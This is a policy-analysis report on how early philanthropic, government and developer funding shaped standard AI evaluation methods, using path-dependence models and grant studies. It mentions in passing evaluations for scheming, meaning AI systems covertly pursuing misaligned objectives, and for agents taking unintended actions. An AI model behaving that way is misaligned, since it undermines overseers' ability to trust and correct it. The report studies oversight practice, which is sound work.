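# How concentrated early funding shapes which AI evaluation methods become standard

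## What AI evaluations are, who pays for them, and what it means for a method to be standard

An AI evaluation measures what an artificial intelligence system can do or tends to do. The term covers the tasks that testers give the system, the conditions under which it attempts them, the scoring, and the report of the results. Developers run evaluations while they build a model and rely on some of them when deciding whether to release it. Governments also run evaluations, as do a small number of third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims.

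Most of these outside organisations are young, and in their first years a few funders paid for much of their work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that early norms about access, evaluation and disclosure act as a kind of soft law, because they shape what formal oversight can later demand. If so, the people who paid for the early tests may also have influenced that oversight.

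### From a test to a release decision

In an invented example, a developer has nearly finished a new model, and its security staff worry that criminals could use it to break into company networks. The staff build forty small simulated networks and hide a short string of text, called a "flag", in each one, on a server that an intruder should not be able to reach. The model gets a command line and two hours per network. It scores one point for each correct flag it returns, with no partial credit.

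The forty tasks and their scoring rule form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre, includes in its definition that a community of researchers typically chooses the benchmark as its shared framework for comparison. The forty networks don't yet meet that part of the definition, because nobody outside the company uses them.

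Testers using a benchmark still have to decide how many attempts the model gets, which software tools it may use, and whether to switch off its safeguards. These choices can greatly change the result. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into a given network on a single try, its chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Testers running the same model on the same tasks would therefore rate it a poor hacker if they allowed one try and a fairly good one if they allowed ten.

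The staff switch the safeguards off and allow ten tries because they want to know what the model can do at its best, which makes this a capability evaluation. If they instead gave the model ordinary office work and watched whether it started hacking unprompted, they would be running a propensity evaluation. Estimating how much crime would follow a release would be a separate task.

The model breaks into 31 of the 40 networks. Whether that is alarming depends on the developer's capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or stop. Suppose the threshold is breaking into a typical mid-sized company without human help. That threshold doesn't include a number, so somebody has to decide that, say, 30 solved tasks count as crossing it. The weak point is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The Frontier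 Model Forum, an association of AI developers, discusses nearly this case in its guidance on outside assessment. It advises reviewers to check whether capture-the-flag exercises, which include the 40 networks, test real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles.

The staff conclude that the model has crossed the threshold. They add a filter that blocks requests for intrusion code and a monitor that flags suspicious accounts, then test whether those safeguards work. Managers judge the remaining risk acceptable and release the model along with a system card, the document in which a developer reports test results and safeguards.

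An outside evaluator could have rerun the forty tasks to check the score, attacked the model with its own methods, or supplied expertise that the developer lacked. The Frontier Model Forum describes all three roles, but concedes that few organisations can fill them and that, without technical standards for capability evaluations, it is hard to compare results from different assessors. Brundage and colleagues surveyed actual practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. System cards often omitted the details of outside testing, and some did not name the evaluators.

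Before anyone decided whether to release the model, people had to choose which danger to test for, which tasks should represent it, how hard to push the model, what score should worry them, and who could check the work. Whoever pays for the evaluation can influence any of these choices, sometimes just by choosing whom to pay.

### Who pays, and for what

A few organisations recur from here on:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, an agent being a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended.
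- Apollo Research tests for scheming, which Apollo Research's *About Apollo* defines as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned objectives.
- Epoch AI is a nonprofit that gathers data on trends in AI and builds benchmarks, of which the best known is FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.
- The AI security institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute and a US centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The US body began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.
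- Coefficient Giving is the grantmaker that called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) describes a close working relationship with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and a growing group of other donors.

Developers pay for testing by their own staff, and they mostly buy measurements relevant to their own models from outsiders. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic.

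Developers also control access to models before release, which no other payer can supply. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free tokens from those companies (tokens are the units of text by which developers bill for model use). A developer could therefore make such an evaluator's work much harder, even though the evaluator's budget is independent. Brundage and colleagues count this dependence on companies' goodwill as a potential conflict of interest.

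Philanthropies often fund an organisation's general work and let it choose its own tests, as Open Philanthropy did with its general support grant to Apollo Research. A funder can still influence the choice of tests by picking evaluators who already share its concerns, but this influence is hard to trace because the funder never has to ask for a particular test. Sometimes a philanthropy does ask for a specific kind of test. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* invited researchers to build benchmarks for AI agents on real-world tasks, and asked for construct validity, tasks with serious consequences, and a continuous scale of performance.

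Governments fund their own testing capacity and tend to focus it on national security. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical staff and tests leading systems before and after release. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It works through voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

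FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, an October 2026 benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI produced under a joint research agreement with the US centre. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. According to Scale, existing benchmarks had focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem instead uses realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. With a different partner, Scale might well have started with a different subject.

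Investors fund evaluators that expect to have something to sell. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit, and that it had raised a first round of investment to build products. It sells a tool that monitors AI coding agents. Philanthropy still supports Apollo's governance work and some of its research. Other customers want analysis. Epoch AI's listed clients include two from the investment industry, Bridgewater's AIA Labs and Sequoia Capital Global Equities.

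It is often impossible to name a single funder for a test. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, and Coefficient Giving later paid for improvements to it. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, then contributed to a pilot of a successor built on open problems, and OpenAI later paid for work on checking the answers to those problems. Some funders also pool their money before granting it. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropies set up together in late 2023, has supported work on the cybersecurity risks of AI agents. METR's first funding on an institutional scale came through the Audacious Project, a collective whose members include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

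### Three things that can become standard

In this report, a standard method is one that most developers, evaluators or regulators use, or that others expect them to use, whether or not a rule requires it. This is looser than a technical standard, like those engineers write for plugs and bolts. AI evaluation has very few technical standards, and Brundage and colleagues call them nascent.

AI developers can face strong expectations to run tests that no law requires. In August 2026 the US administration settled the details of voluntary tests of hacking ability for the most advanced American models and invited Anthropic to the White House to discuss them. The official who announced the tests did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Testing models for hacking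 ability was therefore firmly on the government's agenda before the public knew what the tests involved.

Because a practice differs from a particular test, it helps to distinguish three things. The first is a benchmark, such as FrontierMath or the forty invented networks. The second is a general method, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release. The third is an organisation or a piece of software, such as an evaluator that developers keep returning to or a program in which most testers write and run their tests.

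Benchmarks are the easiest of these to count, because developers publish the scores. But a benchmark can stop being useful when leading systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart, which researchers call saturation. Wide use can make a test unreliable even sooner, since developers may train their models, on purpose or by accident, on material that contains the questions. Scale's head of policy gave FedScoop this reason for keeping DualChem's data private. A benchmark's disappearance is therefore weak evidence about whether its funder had lasting influence.

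General methods last longer and are harder to trace to anyone. METR reports that it prototyped an approach in which developers scale their planned safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on it. The spread of such policies is documented, but METR's role in causing it is less certain, because the claim is METR's own and the idea is simple enough that several groups could have reached it independently.

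Software and organisations can last longer than any one test. The AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a program for building and running evaluations. If the developer in the example had written its forty networks for Inspect, it could discard them all next year and keep using the program, along with the habits of design and scoring that came with it. Developers have few outside evaluators to choose from, so a group that won early support may still be a candidate long after it has retired its first tests.

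Whether funders set the standard depends on which of the three kinds of standard is meant, because a funder can influence one much more than another. For example, a funder might have made a particular evaluator prominent without affecting whether companies test for hacking at all.

### Would other funders have produced other standards?

The question is whether different early funders would have produced different standard methods today. "Early" means roughly 2022 to 2024, when the best-known outside evaluators took shape. "Different" means other plausible funders with other priorities. An insurer might have wanted estimates of expected losses, and a civil-rights foundation might have paid for tests of discrimination. Comparing today's methods with what such funders would have bought is more useful than comparing them with a world in which nobody paid for outside testing.

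The share of early money that came from one source is not enough to show how much that source shaped the choice of methods. Suppose one foundation supplied nine tenths of the early money for cyber tests, but every other plausible funder would have chosen the same tests. Replacing that foundation would not have changed which tests were funded. If ten foundations had instead supplied a tenth each, all on the advice of the same few researchers, the range of methods would have been just as narrow despite the dispersed funding.

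Shares of funding also don't show whether an evaluator's funding or its prominence came first. A grantmaker may back an evaluator because developers already use its work, and that grant raises the grantmaker's share even though it didn't make the evaluator prominent. A funder alone cannot turn a test into a standard, because developers still have to run it or give the people who do access to their models.

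The comparison is hard even for a single benchmark such as FrontierMath. Epoch AI approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, so it evidently wanted to build something of the kind and might have done so with another sponsor. But OpenAI supplied technical expertise as well as money, and Epoch argues that working with industry sponsors gives a benchmark more impact in the field. If a charity had funded FrontierMath instead, the benchmark might have contained similar problems but had much less influence on developers.

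Epoch AI's list of donors, which leaves out donations below $70,000, includes only one for 2022, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. For 2026, it also includes another philanthropic fund, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the European Union's AI Office and an investment firm. If choices made in 2022 still determine how people test AI systems, even with so many other funders, there must be a reason besides the original money.

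## How a small early advantage can become permanent

Path dependence is one possible reason a small early advantage can become permanent. A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options. The idea comes from economic history, and its best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. If later testers copied the first AI evaluation methods because other people already used them, the early funders' choices could keep shaping evaluation after their funding ended.

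### Why keyboards say QWERTY

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traces the QWERTY keyboard layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who filed a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars carrying the letters jammed when struck in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and nearly finished the layout. Few people bought the machine, and David estimates that not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters existed in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

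Rival machines without typebars could not jam this way, and some had the more sensible "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David starts with touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and used Remington's layout from the beginning. A keyboard became much more valuable to an office that could hire someone trained on it. As offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn the layout, which in turn gave more offices a reason to buy the machines. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that each new user makes an option more attractive to the next. Retraining typists was also expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was getting cheaper, so manufacturers switched to QWERTY. The result was lock-in, where an early choice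 persists because switching has become costly.

David believes the market settled on the wrong keyboard layout. He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days. He concedes that one story can't establish how much of the world works this way.

### The Pólya urn

David compares the typists' decisions to draws from a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. An urn holds balls of several colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

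Each ball in the urn stands for one project that used a particular method of testing AI systems. A funder that prefers method A has paid for eight of the first ten projects, so the urn starts with 8 balls for A and 2 for B. Each new tester picks a past project at random and copies its method.

If the next tester chooses A, which happens with probability 8/10, A's share rises to 9/11. Otherwise it falls to 8/11. A's expected share after this draw is therefore 0.8 × 9/11 + 0.2 × 8/11 = 0.8, the same as before. Every later draw also leaves the expected share unchanged, so it stays at 80%. The actual share moves around at first and then settles, because one more ball makes little difference to an urn that holds thousands.

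A's final share follows a Beta(8,2) probability distribution, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The chance that this share is below x is 9x⁸ − 8x⁹. For x = 1/2 this gives 10/512, so B ends with the majority about 2% of the time.

A second funder now pays for ten projects that use B. If it does so at the start, A has 8 balls out of 20 and its expected share drops from 80% to 40%. B's chance of ending with the majority rises from 2% to about 82%. If the second funder waits until A has 80 balls out of 100, the same ten projects reduce A's share only to 80/110, or about 73%. Once A has 800 out of 1,000, they reduce its share by less than one percentage point. A late funder therefore has to spend many times as much as an early one to have the same effect.

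In this urn, the two methods are equally good. Suppose instead that B is much more useful, and testers are twice as likely to copy any given B project as any given A project. Ignoring chance, B then catches up when the urn holds 64 balls. If testers are only 10% more likely to copy a B project, B doesn't catch up until the urn holds about 17 million balls. An early grant can therefore keep a slightly worse method ahead for as long as matters in practice, but a much worse one only briefly.

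### Stronger and weaker reinforcement

In the urn so far, a method's chance of gaining the next tester equals its current share, but popularity might have a stronger effect. If the chance is instead proportional to the square of the number of balls, and A has 8 balls to B's 2, A has a 64/68 chance, or 94%, of gaining the next tester. A's lead then tends to widen, and eventually one method gains every new tester. That method will usually be A, though a few lucky draws near the start could make it B.

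Popularity might also have a weaker effect. If a method's chance of being drawn depends on the square root of its number of balls, A, with 80% of the balls, has only a 67% chance of the next draw. Its lead tends to shrink, and two equally good methods end up with half the testers each. If testers found each B project twice as attractive under this rule, B would end with four fifths of the balls however far behind it started, and the early grant would affect only how long that took.

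Monopoly therefore needs reinforcement that is stronger than proportional. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Brian Arthur, 1989) showed how monopoly can arise even when people care about merit as well as popularity. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) set out an earlier version of the model in detail. In that version, two types of buyer arrive in random order. One type prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but each technology becomes more valuable to everyone as more people adopt it.

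A buyer who prefers A gets a + r·n(A) from choosing A and b + r·n(B) from choosing B, where n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of past adopters, r is the value each adopter adds, and a is larger than b. This buyer chooses B instead once B leads by more than (a − b)/r adopters. Buyers who prefer B choose A once A's lead passes a similar limit. Until the lead passes one of these limits, it rises and falls at random. After that, every buyer chooses the leader, so the lead keeps growing.

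Suppose buyers of both types abandon their preferred technology once the other is six adopters ahead. From an even start, each technology has a 50% chance of winning, and the market locks in after 36 adopters on average. Giving A three extra adopters at the start raises its chance of winning to 75%, because its lead has to grow by only three for it to win but fall by nine for it to lose. Giving A three extra adopters when B is already twenty ahead has no effect, because B is still more than six ahead.

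Arthur also says that both technologies can survive if the benefit of having more users levels off, because buyers then go back to choosing by their own preferences.

### When the leading option expires

A keyboard layout can remain standard for a century, but a benchmark loses most of its use once it saturates. Suppose benchmark A has 80 of 100 adoptions and benchmark B has the other 20. If A saturates and none of its advantage carries over to its successor, A's funder bought only a temporary lead, and a newcomer needs to match only B's 20 adoptions.

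Some of the advantage may well carry over to a later benchmark, though. If the team behind A builds a second one that runs on the same software and suits the same trained users, that benchmark might start with half of the 80 balls, 40 against 20. The lasting advantage would then belong to the team or the software.

Methods can also fade gradually. If testers look only at the hundred most recent projects, the urn stops growing, and ten new B projects reduce A's share from 80% to about 72% whether they come in the third year or the thirteenth. Early money then no longer has more influence than later money.

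### What could reinforce a method of AI evaluation

At least six things could play the part that trained typists played for QWERTY:

- Comparability with past scores: a developer that runs last year's benchmark on this year's model can show progress at once. With a new benchmark, somebody has to test the old models again first.
- Shared software: testers who use a program such as Inspect can reuse tasks that others have written for it, and they add tasks of their own.
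- Trained staff: people who have learned to design one kind of test find it easiest to design more of the same kind, and they teach it to new colleagues.
- Citations: researchers who publish a new test usually compare it with well-known ones, which makes those better known still.
- Access to models: a developer has good reason to readmit an evaluator that has already kept its secrets and met its deadlines. It can also deal with only a few outsiders in the weeks before a release.
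- Follow-on grants: a funder can judge a past grantee by finished work, but has little more than a proposal from a newcomer.

Past scores lose most of their value when a benchmark saturates, but software, staff, access and grants can all survive it.

These six mechanisms probably also differ in strength. Monopoly is less likely for benchmarks than for keyboards, because a paper can cite several benchmarks and a developer can report scores on a dozen in the same system card, whereas a typist in the 1890s had good reason to learn only one layout. Access to models before release is scarcer, and an evaluator that gets it may be taking another's place. If any of the six mechanisms can produce a monopoly, access is the most plausible one.

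### When lock-in is a failure

An early choice can last without doing any harm. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) distinguish three claims, which they call degrees of path dependence, and complain that writers on the subject often confuse them.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and is no worse than the alternatives, as when a person parts their hair on the left on a whim and does so for life. In the second, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people end up with a worse outcome even though a better one was feasible and they knew enough to reach it. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third as a failure, because in the other two nobody could have done better with what they knew.

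If a grant in 2023 decided which of two equally good tests of hacking ability became popular, that would be first-degree path dependence. If the popular test had looked better in 2023 but later research showed that its scores didn't predict real break-ins, it would be second-degree. To show third-degree path dependence, a critic has to name a better test that evaluators knew about or could have identified, and show that its benefits would have outweighed the expense and effort of adopting it. The funder would have shaped the standard in all three cases, so showing that it had influence isn't enough to show that it did harm.

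Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that third-degree cases are common, and they explain why using one of Arthur's numerical examples. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B's payoff rises faster as more people join. Arthur's buyers consider only their immediate payoff, so they all choose A, even though B would have created more total value after about fifty adoptions. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that anyone who owned B and understood its potential would pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that with a hundred expected adopters, B's owner could afford to spend up to 2,090 on these payments and A's owner only 1,450. Arthur rules this out by assuming that nobody owns the technologies or sets their price.

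Sony launched the Betamax video recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, with four hours of recording time against Betamax's two, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Buyers wanted to record whole films and football games, and they switched to the format that let them, despite Sony's early lead.

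The objection is weaker for AI evaluation, because many evaluation methods have no owner who could profit from their spread. If a company subsidised the first users of a free program that was better than Inspect, it would have no paying customers later from whom to recover the money. A foundation or a government could pay the subsidy without needing a return, but it would have to work out for itself which program was better. Quality is also harder to judge. Anyone could tell that four hours was longer than two, but people may dispute for years whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and a developer may like a test because its own models do well on it.

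The dispute has never been settled. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, called the three degrees of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy. Douglas Puffert's history of railway gauges, the distance between the rails, falls between the two sides. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes a review that concludes from this history that railway builders lacked perfect foresight but understood the feedback and tried to use it to lock in the gauge they preferred. Funders and evaluators can do the same, so a method's early lead is not necessarily an accident.

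### What grants do to scientists' careers and topics

Of the six mechanisms, follow-on grants have some of the best causal evidence, although it comes from outside AI. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studies a Dutch programme that awards €250,000 grants to recent PhD graduates. Reviewers score the proposals, and everyone above a fixed cut-off wins a grant. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have nearly identical scores, so who wins among them is close to chance. Any large difference between their later careers is therefore probably an effect of the grant.

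Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in research funding than the losers, not counting the first grant. By 2018, 28% of the winners and 19% of the losers were full professors.

Part of the gap arose because only 40% of losers applied for the mid-career grant, against 59% of winners. But the figures also imply that about 44% of the winners who applied succeeded, compared with 25% of the losers. The winners had not pulled ahead in publications or citations, so reviewers may have been rewarding the earlier award itself. Bol and colleagues note that the early grant may also have given winners time to write better proposals. They studied a single national programme, and the effect could well be smaller elsewhere.

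Whether money can change what researchers work on also matters for evaluation methods. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines this at the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes sets money aside for research on a narrow topic and invites applications. For each of about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call for proposals, Myers measured how closely the text of the call resembled the scientist's earlier papers and recorded whether the scientist applied. Comparing how topic familiarity and budget size affect applications gives an estimate of how much more money it takes to get scientists to change direction.

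Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to accept even a small change in direction, a project one standard deviation further from their past work. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, that is roughly the difference between moving on to a dengue vaccine in monkeys and moving on to a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus. The abstract of a working-paper version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year. In a later summary, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million for a 30% change of direction, although a typical call offered only $2–3 million in total.

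Familiarity influenced who applied far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about a hundred times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

A funder therefore gets more for its money by finding people who already do the work it wants than by persuading others to change. If the same holds in AI evaluation, the first funders could choose researchers with suitable interests, while a later funder would have to pay those researchers a great deal to switch methods. The later funder could avoid much of that cost by hiring newcomers who had not yet specialised, which is easier in a young and growing field than in established biomedical laboratories.

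Myers also found that winners of the targeted grants published work closer to the funder's topic than comparable losing applicants did, but the difference faded after four to five years. A single early grant may therefore not keep even its own recipient on a topic permanently without further grants, a growing body of users, or some other reason to stay.

Neither study tracks which methods scientists use. Bol and colleagues tracked money, applications, publications and careers, so a Dutch grant winner who changed methods every few years could still have counted as a success. Myers's measure of similarity doesn't separate a new technique from a new subject. Both studies also cover only scientists who applied for grants or might have applied, whereas a method becomes standard when people the funder never paid adopt it.

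## Four accounts of why an evaluation method becomes standard

The Pólya urn shows how an early choice can last, but not who made it, and writers on AI evaluation disagree about that. Critics of the field's culture think its first funders set an agenda that has lasted longer than their grants. The largest of those funders believes it supported work nobody else would fund, and now wants other funders to join it. Some governance researchers think developers decide which methods become standard, because developers control the models. Researchers who study benchmarks have a simpler explanation, that useful tests spread regardless of who funds them.

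These accounts can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about a world with other funders.

### Early funders set the agenda, and it sticks

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put large sums into AI safety and related causes through a grantmaker called the Future Fund. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton started from that fund when they studied who works on AI safety. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), they argue that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups included effective altruists, who try to work out where a donation does the most good, and longtermists, who give great weight to the welfare of future generations.

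The community grew through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who joins a campus reading group, takes a job building language models and reads the forums' safety papers in the evenings. Many such people now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring the community's ideas with them. The community kept going after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund closed. Once a funder has paid to recruit and train people, those people can spread its concerns without further grants.

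In the Overthink interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described a community that was fairly small in 2022 but very well funded. It had built its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, and had helped create a grant pool of about $20 million at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research.

A funder can prompt researchers to create new tests by offering prizes. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, offered $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences in prizes for safety benchmarks (*USD250k in Prizes*). Only benchmarks created after the competition opened were eligible.

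Early funders had unusual freedom to choose whom to back. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, changed his mind about AI risk. In 2011 he declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly because few people qualified to judge its work endorsed it. By 2016 he had concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the subject, a view that leaves a funder to decide for itself who the experts are.

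The funder had also studied how to build a field. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examined eight fields and movements, including bioethics, geriatrics and the conservative legal movement. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he found that the obvious methods, such as paying for conferences, fellowships and professorships, often work. Eight cases of uneven depth aren't enough to establish how often these methods work, but the study shows that the funder expected its early grants to shape a field.

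In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht describes how such influence can reach governments. Many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that urge governments to rely on evaluations. These groups present themselves as independent, but in effect they lobby for work that their funders' other grantees will carry out. If a government then adopts an evaluator's method, its decision is weaker evidence that the method was the best available, because the same funders supported both the evaluator and some of the lobbying for evaluations. Leicht thinks the overlap arose for good reasons, since safety-minded funders sustained evaluators when no market would have. The main concern is that political opponents can easily portray the arrangement as a conflict of interest.

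Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI think it was a mistake to focus on testing for dangerous abilities. They argue that such testing rests on the assumption that a company may build and release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. They would make the company prove safety first. They also argue that test results don't constrain anyone unless a law attaches consequences to them, and that money for testing drew people away from campaigning for such a law. Defenders of evaluation reply that legislators can require outside testing more easily once competent testers exist. They draw a parallel with American drug regulation, which began to require proof of both safety and efficacy only in 1962, after decades of weaker rules. If the campaigners are right, early funding displaced a political campaign, a loss that comparing benchmarks would not reveal.

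The timing of the money fits poorly with the agenda-setting account. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events up to June 2026, lists no grants itemised as evaluation funding before 2024 and about $96.7 million from 2024 on. Government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union supplied about $76 million of this, while Open Philanthropy supplied only $1.5 million.

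These figures understate the philanthropists' role because they leave out general support for evaluators, such as the early grant to Apollo Research, and include all $36.5 million from Canada's institute as evaluation money. Public money isn't always a separate influence. The dataset counts a $20 million National Science Foundation programme as government funding, but this appears to be the pool that Ahmed credits to the AI safety community.

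Still, *A Genealogy of AI Safety* says government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, when some of the best-known evaluators were only a year old. In the urn model, a second funder who arrives that early can change the outcome a great deal. If philanthropists' methods became standard anyway, governments must have copied them, hired the people who used them, or independently wanted the same things.

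Concentrated money also doesn't produce evaluation unless funders ask for it. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that about a dozen institutions dominate the $350–600 million that goes to AI in developing countries each year, and it identifies none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its grants. The paper argues that funders have a first-mover advantage, but these funders have not yet used theirs.

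### Somebody had to pay first

Once someone publishes a good test, people who contributed nothing can use it too. Each possible buyer therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay. Economists call such things public goods, and markets tend to supply too few of them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) places tests of the most advanced AI in this class, alongside the measurement standards that NIST maintains. It recommends that governments pay for these tests and that the law insulate the testers from the companies whose systems they test.

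On this account, a few philanthropists paid for evaluations because governments and companies had not yet done so, and their share of the funding should fall as others start to contribute. Coefficient Giving, one of these funders, makes this case in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It lists among its successes its support for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks from Stanford, and LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, both of which testers now use before models are released. It also funded Epoch AI's public data on AI trends, which it thinks companies have little commercial reason to produce.

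Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures supply "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety, and that other donors could correct their blind spots. It admits it was slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, while a smaller fund was already paying for such work. It also says it passes over some promising grants, such as those to conservative policy groups, because they don't suit Good Ventures. These admissions deserve some weight, although a funder trying to attract other donors has a reason to stress what it misses.

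It also argues that the whole field is underfunded. Philanthropists spent about $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023, which Coefficient Giving puts at around twenty times what they spent on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750 million for the latter, only part of which went to evaluation.

There is some evidence that other funding was hard to find. A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that moving into AI safety would have meant losing research funding and supporting fewer students. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and suggests that they may have given up some of academia's strengths by doing so. Even when a philanthropist funds a subject that others have neglected, they can end up deciding who works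 on it.

Extra donors may also reduce the original funder's share less than expected. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. Suppose an evaluator will take at most half its budget from Good Ventures and has reached that limit. Each new dollar from outside lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures, so its budget can grow while Good Ventures' share stays at half. With a limit of one third, each outside dollar lets it accept another 50 cents, and the share stays at one third.

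A funder's advice can spread its judgement even when the money comes from elsewhere. Coefficient Giving advises more than twenty individual donors and offers to build grant portfolios tailored to each donor's interests. It also welcomes independent advisers and names two. But if the new donors mostly back evaluators that Coefficient Giving has already found, it will still be the main selector of which evaluators get funded, even though the field has many funders.

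The strongest evidence against the public-goods account would be that other funders had been willing to pay all along. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records about $268 million of venture capital for AI security and safety companies, including Protect AI, Gray Swan and Lakera, so investors evidently expect some kinds of testing to find customers. But Leicht distinguishes this market, which serves companies' immediate commercial needs, from tests of more distant dangers. The investment also began only in 2023, so it provides little evidence about who would have paid in 2022.

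Other funders have since appeared. The UK's AI Security Institute alone reports £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. But most of the new capacity is in rich countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) looks at Africa and finds good individual evaluations but no public record of an institution that combines a permanent team, a multi-year mandate and its own computing power. It argues that project grants can pay for a test but rarely for people to keep testing each new version of a model.

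The next large donors may come from an AI developer. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged shares, and *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* quotes an estimate that these would be worth about $37.8 billion if the company went public at its valuation at the time. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has given away in total. Even a small part of it could end one philanthropist's dominance of evaluation funding, but the new donors' wealth would come from a company whose models evaluators test.

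### Developers decide

Developers' control over access to unreleased models is only part of their influence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the leading developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public learns and how people interpret it. Developers usually invite or hire the outside testers. Invited testers may face limits on what they can report, and hired ones have a conflict of interest.

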